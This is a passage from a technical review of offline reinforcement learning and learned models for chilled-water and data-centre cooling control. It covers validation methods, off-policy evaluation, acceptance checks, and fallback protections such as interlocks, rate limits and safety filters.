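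Q is the estimated future reward, φ the error in rebuilding the pair, and a_prev the previous action, so the last term discourages abrupt moves. On a simulated reactor start-up, HOFLON earned an average reward of 13,044, compared with 10,583 for IQL and 10,135 for the controllers that produced the data. Durkin and colleagues think IQL kept too close to the logged actions and missed slightly unfamiliar ones that were better. They used λ₁ = 0.08 for the reactor but 0.45 for the paper machine, so a value that suits one plant is a poor guide to the right value for another. They also note that a larger λ₁ can hide errors in Q while ruling out useful moves.

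HOFLON fits its Q-function to the total reward that followed each logged action. This avoids the unstable updates of ordinary Q-learning, and it makes sense when every recording is one complete start-up. In a commissioning log, the total after an hour without tests may include the throttling test that came next, which would lower the estimated value of an efficient setting used during that hour. Using the method on such a log would require ending each sum where the next test begins.

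Predictive control can use the same kind of penalty, by adding λ · u to the cost of each predicted step. Unlike with a trained policy, engineers can then change λ or add a limit without retraining anything. The drawback is the computing effort, which Bloor and colleagues describe as a limit on predictive control when some choices are discrete, such as which chillers run.

### Correcting the actions of a finished policy

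The corrected scores in the reactor table come from a method that leaves the policy as it is and adjusts each action just before the plant receives it. Durkin and colleagues trained a network to predict a cost c from the state and the action, where the cost is the distance of polymer concentration and temperature from their setpoints. The controller then moves the proposed action a small step downhill:

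a_new = a − η · ∇c(s, a),

where ∇c is the slope of the predicted cost with respect to the action and η is the size of the step.

The slope of an ordinary network can point in almost any direction, so the researchers used an *input-convex* network. For every state, its predicted cost is bowl-shaped in the action, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. They ensured this shape by allowing only non-negative weights on the path from the action to the cost and using activation functions that are convex and never decrease.

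The convex network predicted less accurately than an ordinary network of the same size, with a mean error of 2.20 against 0.47 on the upward grade change, but it gave steadier control. The two networks' slopes for the coolant temperature often had opposite signs, and the ordinary network's slopes were generally smaller. This suggests that the ordinary network's cost predictions depended mostly on the state and little on the action, as with the models trained on routine building data.

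Correction raised the clone's score from 4.7 to 66.9 on the upward grade change but caused some overshoot. It added little to IQL. In the start-up task it slightly lowered IQL's average, although the worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

For a cooling plant, the method has two weak points. First, the cost network learns from the same log as the policy, so at part load its slope may be as unreliable as the action it corrects. Second, a cost is not always bowl-shaped. A supply temperature may have a single best value, but the power drawn at a given load can rise and fall as chillers switch on and off. The correction, which Durkin and colleagues call a safety layer, only nudges actions towards lower predicted cost and does not guarantee that temperature or flow will stay within limits.

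### Putting physics into the model

Physical equations can be used where data is missing, as in the mild-weather cell of the audit. Engineers then estimate only a small set of parameters, such as a cooling tower's heat transfer or a chiller's efficiency curve. A few well-chosen tests can be enough, and stress tests help because they cover a wide range of flows.

A common compromise adds a learned correction to the physical model:

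minimise over θ and g: Σ (y − f(s, a; θ) − g(s, a))² + μ · ‖g‖².

In this formula, y is the measured value, f is the physical model with parameters θ, and g is a flexible correction. The last term, with weight μ, keeps the correction small unless the data clearly support a larger one. With a suitable choice of g, the prediction therefore relies on the physical model in conditions the log doesn't cover. This still assumes that the parameters stay the same, but a tower coefficient fitted in dry, freezing air may be wrong in humid summer weather. Even a physically sensible model can have its optimum in the wrong place.

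A weaker physical constraint fixes only the direction of an effect. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* applies this kind of constraint to a model of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States. The model uses a set of decision trees to predict the power drawn by pumps, fans and other support equipment. The data cover 2023, with 49,869 records at ten-minute intervals.

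On a random fifth of the records, the average error was 0.026 MW, or about 4% of the typical power. That is a good fit, but the test rows are only ten minutes from training rows, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in unfamiliar conditions.

The Frontier study then uses the model to look for waste. It adds up the measured power above the prediction, counting zero when the measured power was lower, and finds an excess of 85.2 MWh for the year. Next, a program replays the year with small changes to each record, such as a supply temperature up to 1.5 °C higher or flows up to 10% lower, and calculates the saving. The total is 126.8 MWh with physical limits alone, and 82.1 MWh if the saving in each interval is capped at the excess. Stricter filters, which drop unfamiliar conditions, very small savings and rapid switching, leave 13.4 MWh, worth about $800.

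The larger figures deserve little trust. If a model's errors are centred on zero, counting only the positive ones produces an apparent excess of half the average error, even in a plant with no waste. Half of Frontier's average error across the training and test records, added up over a year, is about 86 MWh, which is nearly all of the reported excess. The paper argues that random errors largely cancel over a year, but they cannot cancel when negative errors are counted as zero. Its savings have the same flaw, because they compare measured power with predicted power. The 13.4 MWh figure is more credible, though the median saving behind it, 35 kW, is not much larger than the model's average error of 26 kW. Nobody has yet run the proposed settings on the real machine.

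The constraint is still worth copying, since it has almost no downside. The study cannot show that a constrained model finds real savings, even with a full year of data.

A simulator makes further use of physics, because a policy can train in it for as many simulated summers as it needs. Bloor and colleagues describe work on batch bioprocesses by Petsagkourakis and others, who trained a policy at length on an approximate model and then adapted it to the true process. The policy outperformed nonlinear predictive control because it handled uncertainty and model errors better.

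Engineers training a policy for a new plant often vary the simulator's parameters so that the policy can cope with a range of plants. This helps with wrong parameter values but not with errors in the model's structure, such as the omission of a bypass valve that leaks. Adapting the policy to a commissioning log full of throttling could also make it lose the sensible behaviour it learned in simulated normal operation. It is safer to use that log to calibrate the simulator and to adapt the policy later, on data from normal operation.

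### Offline learning in a commercial data centre

The best field evidence for offline reinforcement learning in cooling comes from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. Zhan and colleagues trained a policy entirely on operating records, without a simulator, and let it control the air-cooling units. Each unit blows air over a coil of chilled water, and the policy sets its fan speed and water valve every five minutes. With 11 units, the policy controls 22 settings.

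The reward has four penalties. Two are for energy use, one based on the cube of each fan speed, because fan power grows with the cube of speed, and the other on the valve openings. The other two rise when the air in the cold aisles, which supplies the servers, or the air leaving the units nears or exceeds a limit. The researchers scaled the four terms to a similar average size.

With more than 100 measurements and settings per room, even a long log is thin. The researchers dealt with this partly through the structure of the model, which links each sensor only to nearby sensors and units, and partly through *time-reversal symmetry*. They train two models of the room. One, f, predicts the change from the present state to the next. The other, g, starts from the next state and predicts the change back. The two should cancel, so training penalises

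‖ f(z, v) + g(z + f(z, v), v) ‖²,

where z and v are the network's internal codes for the state and the action. Take a room that warms from 24.0 to 24.3 °C. If f predicts +0.3 and g, starting from 24.3, predicts −0.1, the penalty is (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04.

Despite its name, the condition requires only that two descriptions of the same step agree, not that heat can flow backwards. It helps with scarce data because it uses every row twice and makes the models less likely to learn accidental patterns. Zhan and colleagues can also calculate the mismatch for actions that nobody recorded, so they use it again when they train the policy. They start with the TD3+BC objective, compute Q from the internal codes, and subtract the mismatch as a third term, so the policy avoids actions on which the two models disagree. Agreement does not prove that either model is right, since both learned from the same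 rows.

The researchers had about 20 months of records for room A (180,000 rows) and 15 months for room B (140,000 rows), collected while PID controllers ran the units. The operator at first let the policy control only four units per room, then six, and finally all of them. The table shows the cooling units' electricity use as a percentage of the servers' use.

| Control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
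| PID, two days in May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Policy on 4 units, three days in May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Policy on 6 units, six days in September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Policy on all units, October–November | 3.4% | 4.9% |

These are reductions of 14–21%. Over more than 2,000 hours of live control in 2024, Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the 25 °C limit in the cold aisles. In a longer comparison on four units in room B, the policy ran for 14 days and the PID controllers for the next 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, mostly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves a little further.

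Several things qualify the result. The percentages refer to the cooling units alone, so the saving is about 1% of the servers' electricity. Opening the valves wider could have shifted some energy use to the chillers. The researchers found that pump frequency and water temperature hardly changed when the policy took over, but they did not compare the chillers' electricity. The autumn runs are compared with PID data from May, but the season is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because energy use also fell at the moment of the switch in two autumn before-and-after tests. The runs in the table with every unit under the policy lasted only 24 hours in room A and 55 in room B. For much of the remaining time, PID controllers on the other units could make up for the policy's mistakes.

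Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a test bed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because the data centre would have considered the comparison too risky. They trained the policies on 61 days of records, then ran each method for six hours at each of three loads, with a stricter temperature limit of 22 °C. CQL saved energy but broke the limit, as did an older reinforcement learning method. They report that their method had no violations and the highest efficiency at all three loads. Without the symmetry terms, their policy used more energy at both loads they tried.

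CQL's failure here is a useful warning because it is often described as the cautious choice. It lowers value estimates for unfamiliar actions, but this does not enforce a temperature limit.

The deployment offers some encouragement to the owner of a new plant. Routine records from PID control, though they varied little, were enough to train a policy that improved on the PID controllers. But each room had 23 to 30 times as many rows as the illustrative log, and they came from normal operation. Staying close to the logged actions made sense there because those actions had kept the servers cool for more than a year. In a commissioning log, most of the actions come from stress tests, so staying close to them would pull the policy away from what normal operation needs.

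### When to tune the conventional controller instead

For the illustrative plant, the sensible choice on handover day is probably a physics-based model with a learned correction, used for predictive control in the cold part-load cells marked for training in the audit. The ordinary rows should get extra weight, and the optimiser should be limited to settings near the conventional one. This controller would be used for about a quarter of the year. Many owners will conclude that this is too little to justify the effort yet, and they may well be right.

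It is too early to train a policy if the setpoints never varied within a load band, or if technicians are still repairing faults or retuning loops. It is also too early if the predicted saving is smaller than the model's error on ordinary days held back from training, because the owner then cannot tell a saving from noise, as the Frontier figures show.

In these cases the engineers should spend their remaining time on the conventional controller. It has few parameters, such as the load at which a second chiller starts, the rule that raises the supply temperature in cool weather, and the loop gains. A short test can settle one of these, but a neural network has thousands of parameters and needs data from every season. Learning can still help. Bloor and colleagues describe one method that trains on many simulated processes and then quickly tunes the PID controller of a new one, and another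 that builds the PID structure into the policy. They also point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure stability or bring a measurement exactly to its setpoint, both of which plant operators expect.

Ordinary repairs and tuning may also save more money than a learned policy. Frontier, which already ran efficiently, stood to save about $800 a year by the strict estimate. The air handler with the hunting valves wasted more than 50 times as much, and a fault like that can be repaired without a learned policy. A well-tuned conventional controller also produces better training data, because each month it runs adds rows from the loads and weather that a later policy will have to handle.

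## Testing the policy before it controls the plant

If the owner trains a policy for the cold part-load cells, engineers can test it on a computer with the log and one or two models before it controls anything. They should start with the tests that take the least work, because a model that fails those isn't worth testing further. Passing a test is evidence only for the conditions tested.

### Hold out whole tests, days and regimes

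Neighbouring rows are nearly identical, so engineers should hold out larger blocks instead of random rows. Holding out whole days measures the error in regimes that the log covers. To measure the error in a regime the model wasn't trained on, engineers can hold out all the data from one regime, such as ordinary running at 50–65% load. They should report the error separately for each regime.

How data are split between training and testing can change the verdict on a model. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a program that detects leaks from pressure readings. An earlier study from the same research programme had reported 100% accuracy. The data came from a six-metre laboratory pipe carrying air and water at 15 combinations of flow speeds, each with no leak, one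 leak or two. The program classified 93.3% of test readings correctly when they came from combinations seen in training. When the researchers held out one combination at a time, accuracy fell to 59.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and the program raised a false alarm on 34.1% of the samples without a leak. None of the nine classifiers they tried exceeded 61.6% on this test, so the choice of algorithm was not the main problem.

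The 93.3% came from training on the first 80% of the readings and testing on the rest. Splitting the data by time is therefore not enough if the same conditions appear in both sets, as in the illustrative log, where the last four days are as cold as the first 17. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a ship's fuel use, makes the same point. The ship's mean draft stayed constant throughout the held-out period, which may have covered only one loading condition.

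A stricter split does not always change the result much. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, trained models of a small drone on recorded flights. Taking a quarter of the training data from the test flights lowered the apparent position error after one second by 12.1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero. The flights included many repeats of the same few manoeuvres, so a held-out flight probably resembled some of the training flights. In the leak study, by contrast, the held-out condition was new. Leaving out whole regimes is therefore the more demanding test, and the more relevant one for a commissioning log.

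Each of the 18 holds in the 24-hour test programme is a separate event, so engineers can leave out one hold at a time, and then one whole load level at a time. The second test gives only three results, which are valuable but cannot precisely describe load levels in general. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical research, makes the same point about leaving out each of three medical centres in turn.

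The guide also recommends a final test set that nobody uses to choose a model, a stopping point or a threshold. If engineers try 20 models and keep the one with the lowest error on the final test days, they have in effect trained on those days. The illustrative log has so little normal operation that setting aside even two days of it leaves noticeably less for training, but without them the owner has no unbiased error figure.

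### Check the effect of each action

Since a model can predict held-out days well and still get the effect of an action wrong, engineers should test the effect directly. They start the model from a recorded state, raise one action by a small amount δ, then lower it by the same amount, and leave the other inputs alone. The predicted effect per unit of action is

S = [ŷ(s, a + δ) − ŷ(s, a − δ)] / (2δ),

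where ŷ is the predicted quantity, such as the return water temperature an hour later. They repeat this for every control and for many start states in each cell of the audit table. Luo and colleagues used sensitivity tests in their work on chiller plants too.

Engineers should first check that each predicted change has the right sign. At a constant load, more flow must reduce the water's temperature rise, and a faster pump must draw more power. Total power can rise or fall when the pump speeds up, because the chiller may use less electricity, so they should test the pump and chiller predictions separately.

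Checking the size of an effect requires a reference value. In the throttling example with a load Q of 1,000 kW, the heat balance gives a slope of −Q/(m²c), or −0.41 K per kg/s at a flow of 24 kg/s. The straight line through the two tests has a slope of −0.83 K per kg/s at every flow. It has the correct sign, but it is twice as steep as the true slope at 24 kg/s and more than five times as steep at 40 kg/s. Where no equation exists, a held-out step test can supply the reference.

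Jiang and Dong (2024), in *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control*, turned the sign test into a procedure and applied it to models of cooling in a simulated house in Denver. At each time step they replaced the planned cooling with either maximum cooling or none, and added up the degrees by which the predicted temperature moved the wrong way. They compared a standard recurrent network with one whose structure guarantees the right direction. The standard network predicted temperatures slightly better but had learned contradictory effects. When the networks were used to control the cooling, temperature limit violations totaled 89 degree-hours with the standard network and 0.57 with the constrained one.

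The procedure's second measure, for the size of the response, compares the model's temperature changes after random changes in cooling with those in the recorded data. This is risky with a commissioning log, because if feedback has distorted the recorded responses, a model that reproduces the distortion will score well. The reference data should therefore come from tests in which engineers or a random programme set the controls.

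Models with built-in physics need the test too. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) proves that its building models always respond to heating and cooling in the right direction, provided certain coefficients are positive and small enough. The proof also requires that the free-form part of the model does not take the heating power, the room temperatures or the outdoor temperature as inputs. The learned correction g(s, a) recommended for the illustrative plant takes the action as an input, so it could reverse an effect that the physical equations model correctly.

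Learned models commonly respond too weakly to control inputs. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), a network learned to predict a simulated vehicle's movements. Near obstacles, the data contained many positions but little variety in steering, and the network underestimated the effect of steering there. The same can happen with data from normal operation under a fixed control rule.

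Longer training does not reliably improve control. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated population of nerve cells whose sensitivity to the control signal varied and was hidden from the network. At high sensitivity, longer training improved the predictions but made the control worse. When the network also received an estimate of the sensitivity, longer training improved both. Engineers who stop training when the prediction error is lowest may pick a poor model for control, so they should run the sensitivity test on several saved versions.

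### Run the policy in a second model

The next test examines the policy rather than the model, and it requires a second model that was not used in training. If the policy were scored on the training model, that model's errors would look like savings. In the example with 20 equally good settings, one setting appeared to draw 91 kW. A second model with independent errors would, on average, predict its true draw of 100 kW.

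The second model should have a different structure, so that it is less likely to share the first one's errors. The designers' physics-based simulation is a good choice if engineers calibrate it on tests that the first model did not use. The engineers should run the policy and the conventional controller in it with the same weather, load and starting temperatures, so that errors that affect both controllers equally cancel in the comparison. If the saving shrinks from 10% in the training model to 2% in the second, either model may be wrong, and the engineers should find out which settings account for the gap.

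A Stanford course report, *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient GPU Data-Center Cooling* (Chien, 2026), shows how much can depend on this step. Five networks learned to predict the cooling system of Marconi100, a 980-node supercomputer in Italy, from data recorded under PID control. At each step, a planner compared 512 random action sequences and applied the best. Over 64 five-minute test episodes, the planner used 8.15% less cooling energy than the logged controller and broke no temperature limit, but both results were calculated in the learned model.

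The planner cut the pump speed from nearly 100% to 51–67%, although the log contains almost no variation in pump speed. Replaying the logged actions therefore tests the model only at speeds near 100%. The model's score in that replay was −7.94, close to the −7.98 from the recorded data, but this match does not support the report's conclusion that the gains are not artefacts of the model. The planner's win in all 64 episodes does not support it either, because the same model produced every episode.

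A heat balance would have been a useful extra check. If flow is proportional to pump speed and the heat load stays the same, the water's temperature rise must be about 1.5 to 2 times as large at the planner's speeds. Five minutes may also be too short, because water and equipment store heat, so a cut in flow can seem harmless until they warm up. Chien acknowledges that the savings are simulated and asks that the policy run in shadow mode, on live measurements but without controlling the plant, before anyone uses it.

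### When a well-fitted model has the wrong optimum

Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, tested whether full data coverage makes a model safe to use, on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an industrial chemical. A program for *real-time optimisation* looks for the most profitable steady settings and passes them to the control loops as setpoints. Here it chose five settings: three feed rates, the share of gas to recycle and the reactor temperature. A single combination is the most profitable, earning $292.87 a second.

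The researchers generated training data by applying 200 random inputs, and held out 30% of them for validation. They varied the feeds and recycle shares by up to 30% around their best values and the temperature by up to 10%, and held each input long enough for the data to show steady operation. The optimiser could search only within these ranges. Engineers can rarely make such large changes on a real plant, so this data was better than most could obtain.

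They compared two kinds of model. The *hybrid* kept the known mass balances and used neural networks only for the two reaction rates. The *black box* used one network for the whole reactor. They trained 20 copies of each version from different random starts.

| Model | Error on held-out data | Profit lost when the plant used the model's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid trained on measured reaction rates | 0.7% | Negligible |
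| Hybrid trained on concentrations, starting from the copy above | 1.5% | Near zero only occasionally |
| Hybrid trained on concentrations | 2.2% | Just over 30% at worst |
| Black box trained on concentrations | 4.8% | Over 50% at worst |

(The last two rows cover training with and without measurement noise, which made little difference to the errors on held-out data.)

Searches from different starting points found many false optima in these models, although the plant has only one optimum. Most of the models would still have passed an ordinary review, because the concentration curves fitted closely and the 20 copies differed too little to give a warning.

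For comparison, the researchers fitted a model with the correct form of the rate equations and unknown parameters. It used about 0.25% of the data and lost at most 1.3% of the profit, even with 1% measurement noise, so the data contained enough information to find the optimum. The hybrid trained on reaction rates also found the optimum, although a real plant seldom measures those rates. Further training on concentrations usually moved that hybrid away from the right answer, even without noise. A smaller learning rate reduced this drift, but only by preserving an answer the researchers had supplied.

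The optimiser in this study failed even though its training data spanned the whole search range. Such failures are usually attributed to the optimiser leaving the data, but the usual remedy of confining it to recorded conditions would not have helped here, because it never left them. A policy can therefore pass the coverage audit, stay within its permitted range and still choose badly. The large gaps in a commissioning log also cause extrapolation errors.

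The losses were large partly because the plant's profit is only 7.4% of its revenue, so a 1% error in predicted revenue shifts the predicted profit by about 13.5%. The running cost of a cooling plant is a sum of power draws, and a 1% error in each shifts the total by 1% at most. But an expected saving of 5% is also a small difference between two large costs, so small errors in those costs can shift it much more. The optimiser was also free to move anywhere in its range, while a controller held close to conventional settings has less room for a costly mistake. The study covers one simulated process, and other training methods might do better.

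Dake and colleagues propose that anyone offering such a model should first show that it can find a known optimum. For a cooling plant, engineers can take a simulator whose best settings they can calculate, generate an artificial log with the real log's mix of stress tests and idle hours, and train on it exactly as they would on the real one. If the resulting settings cost more in the simulator than the conventional ones, the training method is not ready for the plant. Passing this test does not prove that the method will work on the real log, since the real plant may differ from the simulator in ways that matter.

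### Look for conditions that break the policy

An average over a typical year can hide a few dangerous hours. Engineers should therefore search the second model for conditions in which the policy fails. For a run with conditions z, the safety margin for the supply water is

margin(z) = minimum over time of [temperature limit − supply temperature],

where z includes the starting temperatures, changes in load, the weather and sensor errors. A negative margin means that the policy broke the limit.

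Testing the policy under random conditions is a reasonable start but can miss rare failures. If n independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 simulated days without a failure, the policy could still fail on 1% of days, or three to four times a year. This bound holds only for the mix of conditions the engineers sampled.

An optimiser can search more efficiently by adjusting z to make the margin as small as possible. For the example plant, it could combine a jump in load from 40% to 60% with a chiller trip and a temperature sensor that reads 1 °C too low. It may also find failures that result from errors in the second model and could never happen in the real plant. An engineer therefore has to check each case, and a doubtful one may justify a short test on site while the load banks are still there.

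The error statistics must include runs that crash. Suppose 90 of 100 simulated days have a mean temperature error of 0.5 °C, and on the other ten the simulation diverges and stops. The average error is 0.95 °C if each of those ten days counts as 5 °C, but only 0.5 °C if they are left out. Shulman similarly assigns an error of two metres to any run of the drone models that diverges.

### Estimate the policy's performance from the log

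*Off-policy evaluation* means using data recorded under another controller to estimate how a new policy would perform. Owners like it because it uses measurements from their own plant. The three main approaches all work poorly on a commissioning log.

*Importance sampling* uses only recorded results and reweights them. If hour i of the log had the total reward Rᵢ, the estimate for the new policy π is

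(1/n) × Σ Rᵢ × Π [π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)],

where b is the logging controller's probability of choosing the action, and the product Π runs over the steps of the hour. Hours in which the logging controller acted as the new policy would have done receive a large weight, and the others receive little or none.

Assume that the policy always picks one definite action and that the logged action matches it with a probability of one half at each step. With five-minute steps, an hour has 12 of them, and the probability that they all match is

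(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096 ≈ 0.00024.

The expected number of matches in the 504 hours of the illustrative log is 504 × 0.00024 ≈ 0.12. There is an 88% chance of no match, in which case the estimate is zero however well the policy performs. If one hour matches, its weight is 4,096 and it alone determines the estimate. Getting 100 matching hours would take about 47 years of data.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If setpoints stay constant for an hour at a time, matches cluster and a whole hour is more likely to match. The chance also rises if the policy resembles the logging controller. With a match probability of 0.9 per step, about 142 of the 504 hours would match, but a policy that so rarely departs from the old controller can hardly save much. If the logging controller follows fixed rules, every action other than the one it chooses has a probability of zero, and weighting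 the data cannot supply the missing results for those actions.

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids these products. A program repeatedly fits Q(s, a), here the total future reward under the new policy, to the target

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)).

This target uses the new policy's own action in the next state, unlike the Q-learning target. The method needs no probabilities, so it works with fixed rules. However, it needs a value for π(s′), even if nobody ever tried that action.

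For example, suppose that at high load the log contains only throttled flow, which costs 90 per step, while the new policy would use the conventional setting, which actually costs 78. Suppose also that the state stays the same and γ is 0.9. If the network estimates that choosing the conventional setting once lowers the total cost by g, the fitted total for the new policy is 900 − 10g, or 90 − g per step. The correct g is 12. A network that ignores the action has g = 0 and gives a cost of 90 per step, and one that estimates g = 30 gives 60, yet both fit every row of the log perfectly.

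The remaining approach is to learn a model from the log and run the new policy in it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested this on simulated building data with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning*. They ruled out importance sampling because building controllers mostly follow fixed rules, and mentioned fitting the value function directly but did not test it. The data covered a 600 m² space, heated from January to March by a simple controller that adjusted the supply water temperature. They fitted a linear model to the data and used it to estimate the performance of ten new policies, which they then ran in the original simulator.

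The average error was 1.84% for the energy cost and 14.1% for the comfort cost. The estimates were consistently too high, but this barely changed the ranking, and an engineer using them would have picked the right policy from the ten. To measure uncertainty, the researchers refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data. Some true values still lay outside the resulting 95% intervals. Chen and colleagues explain that resampling cannot reveal an error in the model's form or the effect of conditions missing from the data.

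These figures are probably optimistic for the illustrative plant. The ten policies had all learned to imitate the controller that produced the data, so they stayed close to the recorded actions, whereas a policy meant to replace throttled flow would depart from them. The method is still useful for rejecting the worst of several candidates, but an interval from resampling does not prove that the rooms will stay comfortable.

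The 24-hour test programme gives a more direct estimate. If the policy's choice at a given load is one of the six tested combinations, the power measured during that hold shows how much power the choice uses in steady operation. This method covers only three loads in cold weather, but it requires no model.

### Choose settings for a policy that keeps learning

Some policies continue to learn after handover. Engineers must choose settings for them, such as the *learning rate*, which determines how strongly each new measurement changes the policy. Testing several settings on a live plant is slow and risky. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested them in models built from the log of a water treatment plant in Alberta, Canada. Such a model must rank the settings correctly, but it does not need to predict the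 plant's behaviour exactly.

The researchers built two types of model from one week of readings, about 350,000 with 142 measurements each. The nearest-neighbour type searched the log for the three moments most similar to the present and continued from what had followed them. The other type was a neural network. The researchers used each model to rank learning rates for a program that predicted membrane pressure, water temperature and turbidity, then compared the rankings with those from later recorded data. The nearest-neighbour models generally ranked the rates correctly, but the neural networks did not, and their simulated readings often collapsed within about 100 one-second steps.

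This was a prediction task in which the program took no actions, so the study doesn't show that the method can rank settings for a controller. The method also had trouble with changing conditions: for test periods up to three months after the training data, the models' results indicated that the program would need to adapt, but not how much in each period. Using a year of data instead of a week improved the simulated water temperature but worsened the simulated turbidity.

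A nearest-neighbour model only replays logged data, which keeps it stable. But a commissioning log consists mostly of stress tests, so the learning rate that performs best in the model may suit only a plant under test. Restricting the model to normal operation would leave 756 rows, a tiny fraction of what Coblin and colleagues had. Switching off learning at handover and retraining the policy later is safer for the illustrative plant.

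### An acceptance checklist

The owner and the engineers should agree on the pass criteria in writing before anyone sees the results. The drone study shows why. An exploratory round produced a large effect, but reviewers found flaws in the design. After Shulman corrected the flaws and set the decision rule in advance, the main result no longer passed.

The limits below are invented for the illustrative plant, and another owner would choose different ones. If the policy fails in only some cells of the audit table, the owner can still accept it for the others.

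| Check | What the engineers hand over | Reject the policy if |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | A list of held-out days, tests and regimes, dated before training | Anyone used the final test days to choose a model |
| Error by regime | The mean and largest error in each cell, from whole held-out days | The mean error in supply temperature exceeds 0.5 °C in a cell where the policy will run |
| Effects of actions | The predicted effect of each control, beside a heat balance or step test | A sign is wrong, or a size is off by more than 50% |
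| Second model | Costs and temperatures for the policy and the conventional controller | The saving disappears, or the policy breaks a limit that the conventional controller keeps |
| Known optimum | Results of the same training method on a simulated plant and an artificial log | The recommended settings cost more than the conventional ones |
| Search for failures | The conditions searched and the worst cases, including crashed runs | A plausible condition breaks a temperature or flow limit |
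| Estimate from the log | The method, its uncertainty and the share of the policy's actions outside the recorded range | The expected saving depends mainly on actions that nobody tried |
| Permitted range | The loads, weather and equipment states that passed every check | The control system cannot detect when the plant leaves this range |
| Versions | The versions of the policy, control code and loop settings used in the tests | Any of them has changed since the tests |

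## Limits and fallback control while the policy runs

Suppose the policy for the illustrative plant has passed every check on the acceptance list and now chooses setpoints in cold weather at 50–65% load. It can still go wrong if a sensor fails, the weather changes or the tests missed something. Several protections limit what its choices can do to the equipment, listed here starting with those closest to the plant.

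| Protection | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks or stops equipment | Equipment limits and its own sensor |
| Bounds and rate limits | Restrict the size and speed of each action | Design data |
| Detector | Checks whether the plant's state resembles the training data | The log and a threshold |
| Safety filter | Changes an action whose predicted result breaks a limit | A dynamics model and the limits |
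| Fallback controller | Takes over the supervisory decisions | Its own rules |

The *fallback controller* is the conventional controller, which takes over when operators no longer trust the policy or software flags it as unreliable. Of the five, the detector and the filter usually depend on the commissioning log, so a log full of stress tests weakens them most.

### Interlocks, bounds and rate limits

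An interlock, such as the chiller's proof-of-flow switch, works even if every control layer above it fails. But interlocks act late and abruptly, and the rooms warm up while a tripped chiller restarts. The bounds should therefore stop the policy well before it trips an interlock.

A bound is a minimum or maximum for an action. In one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues controlled, the bounds were 40 to 52 °F (4.4 to 11.1 °C) for the chillers' temperature setpoints and 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute (44 to 341 litres per second) for the condenser water flow. The controller's actions were subject to 59 constraints in total, which it guaranteed by discarding every candidate action that violated one.

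For a new plant, the bounds should come from the designers and manufacturers. The recorded range is a poor guide, because the lowest flow in the illustrative log was throttled. A sensible bound may also depend on the load, since 12 kg/s of water warms by 19.9 K at 1,000 kW but by only 6 K at 300 kW.

A rate limit restricts how far an action can move in one step:

applied action = previous action + (requested change, cut off at ±r).

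With r = 0.5 °C per five-minute step, a policy needs half an hour to raise the supply setpoint from 7 to 10 °C, which gives operators and software time to react. The limit can be looser in the protective direction so that colder water or more flow arrives quickly.

These limits must apply to the final command. In *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, Tatari (2026) blended a learned steering policy with a predictive controller in simulation and limited the result to 0.4 radians in either direction. The predictive controller's output could change by at most 0.15 radians per step, but the blended command had no such limit. The learned policy had about 92% of the weight, so if it swung from one extreme to the other, the blended command could move by about 0.75 radians in one step. The blend also failed in some cases at the edge of the training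 conditions. With 8% of the weight, the predictive controller could not counteract a policy that steered hard the wrong way.

A command within its bounds can still produce a result outside the intended limits. In one of the chiller trials, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the common supply pipe. The policy learned to request 47 °F from the chiller to get 45 °F in the pipe, the upper limit. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same request would put the pipe 2 °F over the limit. A separate check on the measured supply temperature would detect this.

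### Comparing the live state with the training data

The simplest detector looks up the present load, weather and equipment state in the audit table and lets the policy run only in cells the owner has approved. Another option is to measure how far the present state is from the logged rows, which gives a continuous score without abrupt edges between cells. Both can react before the policy acts, but neither detects that a familiar state now behaves differently, for instance because a valve has stuck.

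Ensemble disagreement can miss this too. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained an ensemble of models of a simulated car on 1,500 ordinary drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement between the models stayed low throughout the zone because they had all learned the old behaviour, but the gap between the predicted and observed states rose as soon as the car entered. A filter that used this gap steered the car away from an obstacle, while the filters it was compared with let the car crash.

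The same comparison can be made with water temperatures in a cooling plant, though more slowly. If the water loop has a time constant of 20 minutes, it completes only 22% of its response in five minutes and takes an hour to reach 95%. Prediction error is therefore a good but slow way to detect a changed plant, and it works best alongside a check on the state.

### Filters that change unsafe actions

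A *safety filter* predicts what the policy's action would do and alters it if the result would be unsafe. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, b(s), which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In a simple version of the condition that Schoellig and colleagues give, every action must satisfy

b(f(s, a)) − b(s) ≥ −k · b(s), with k above 0 and at most 1.

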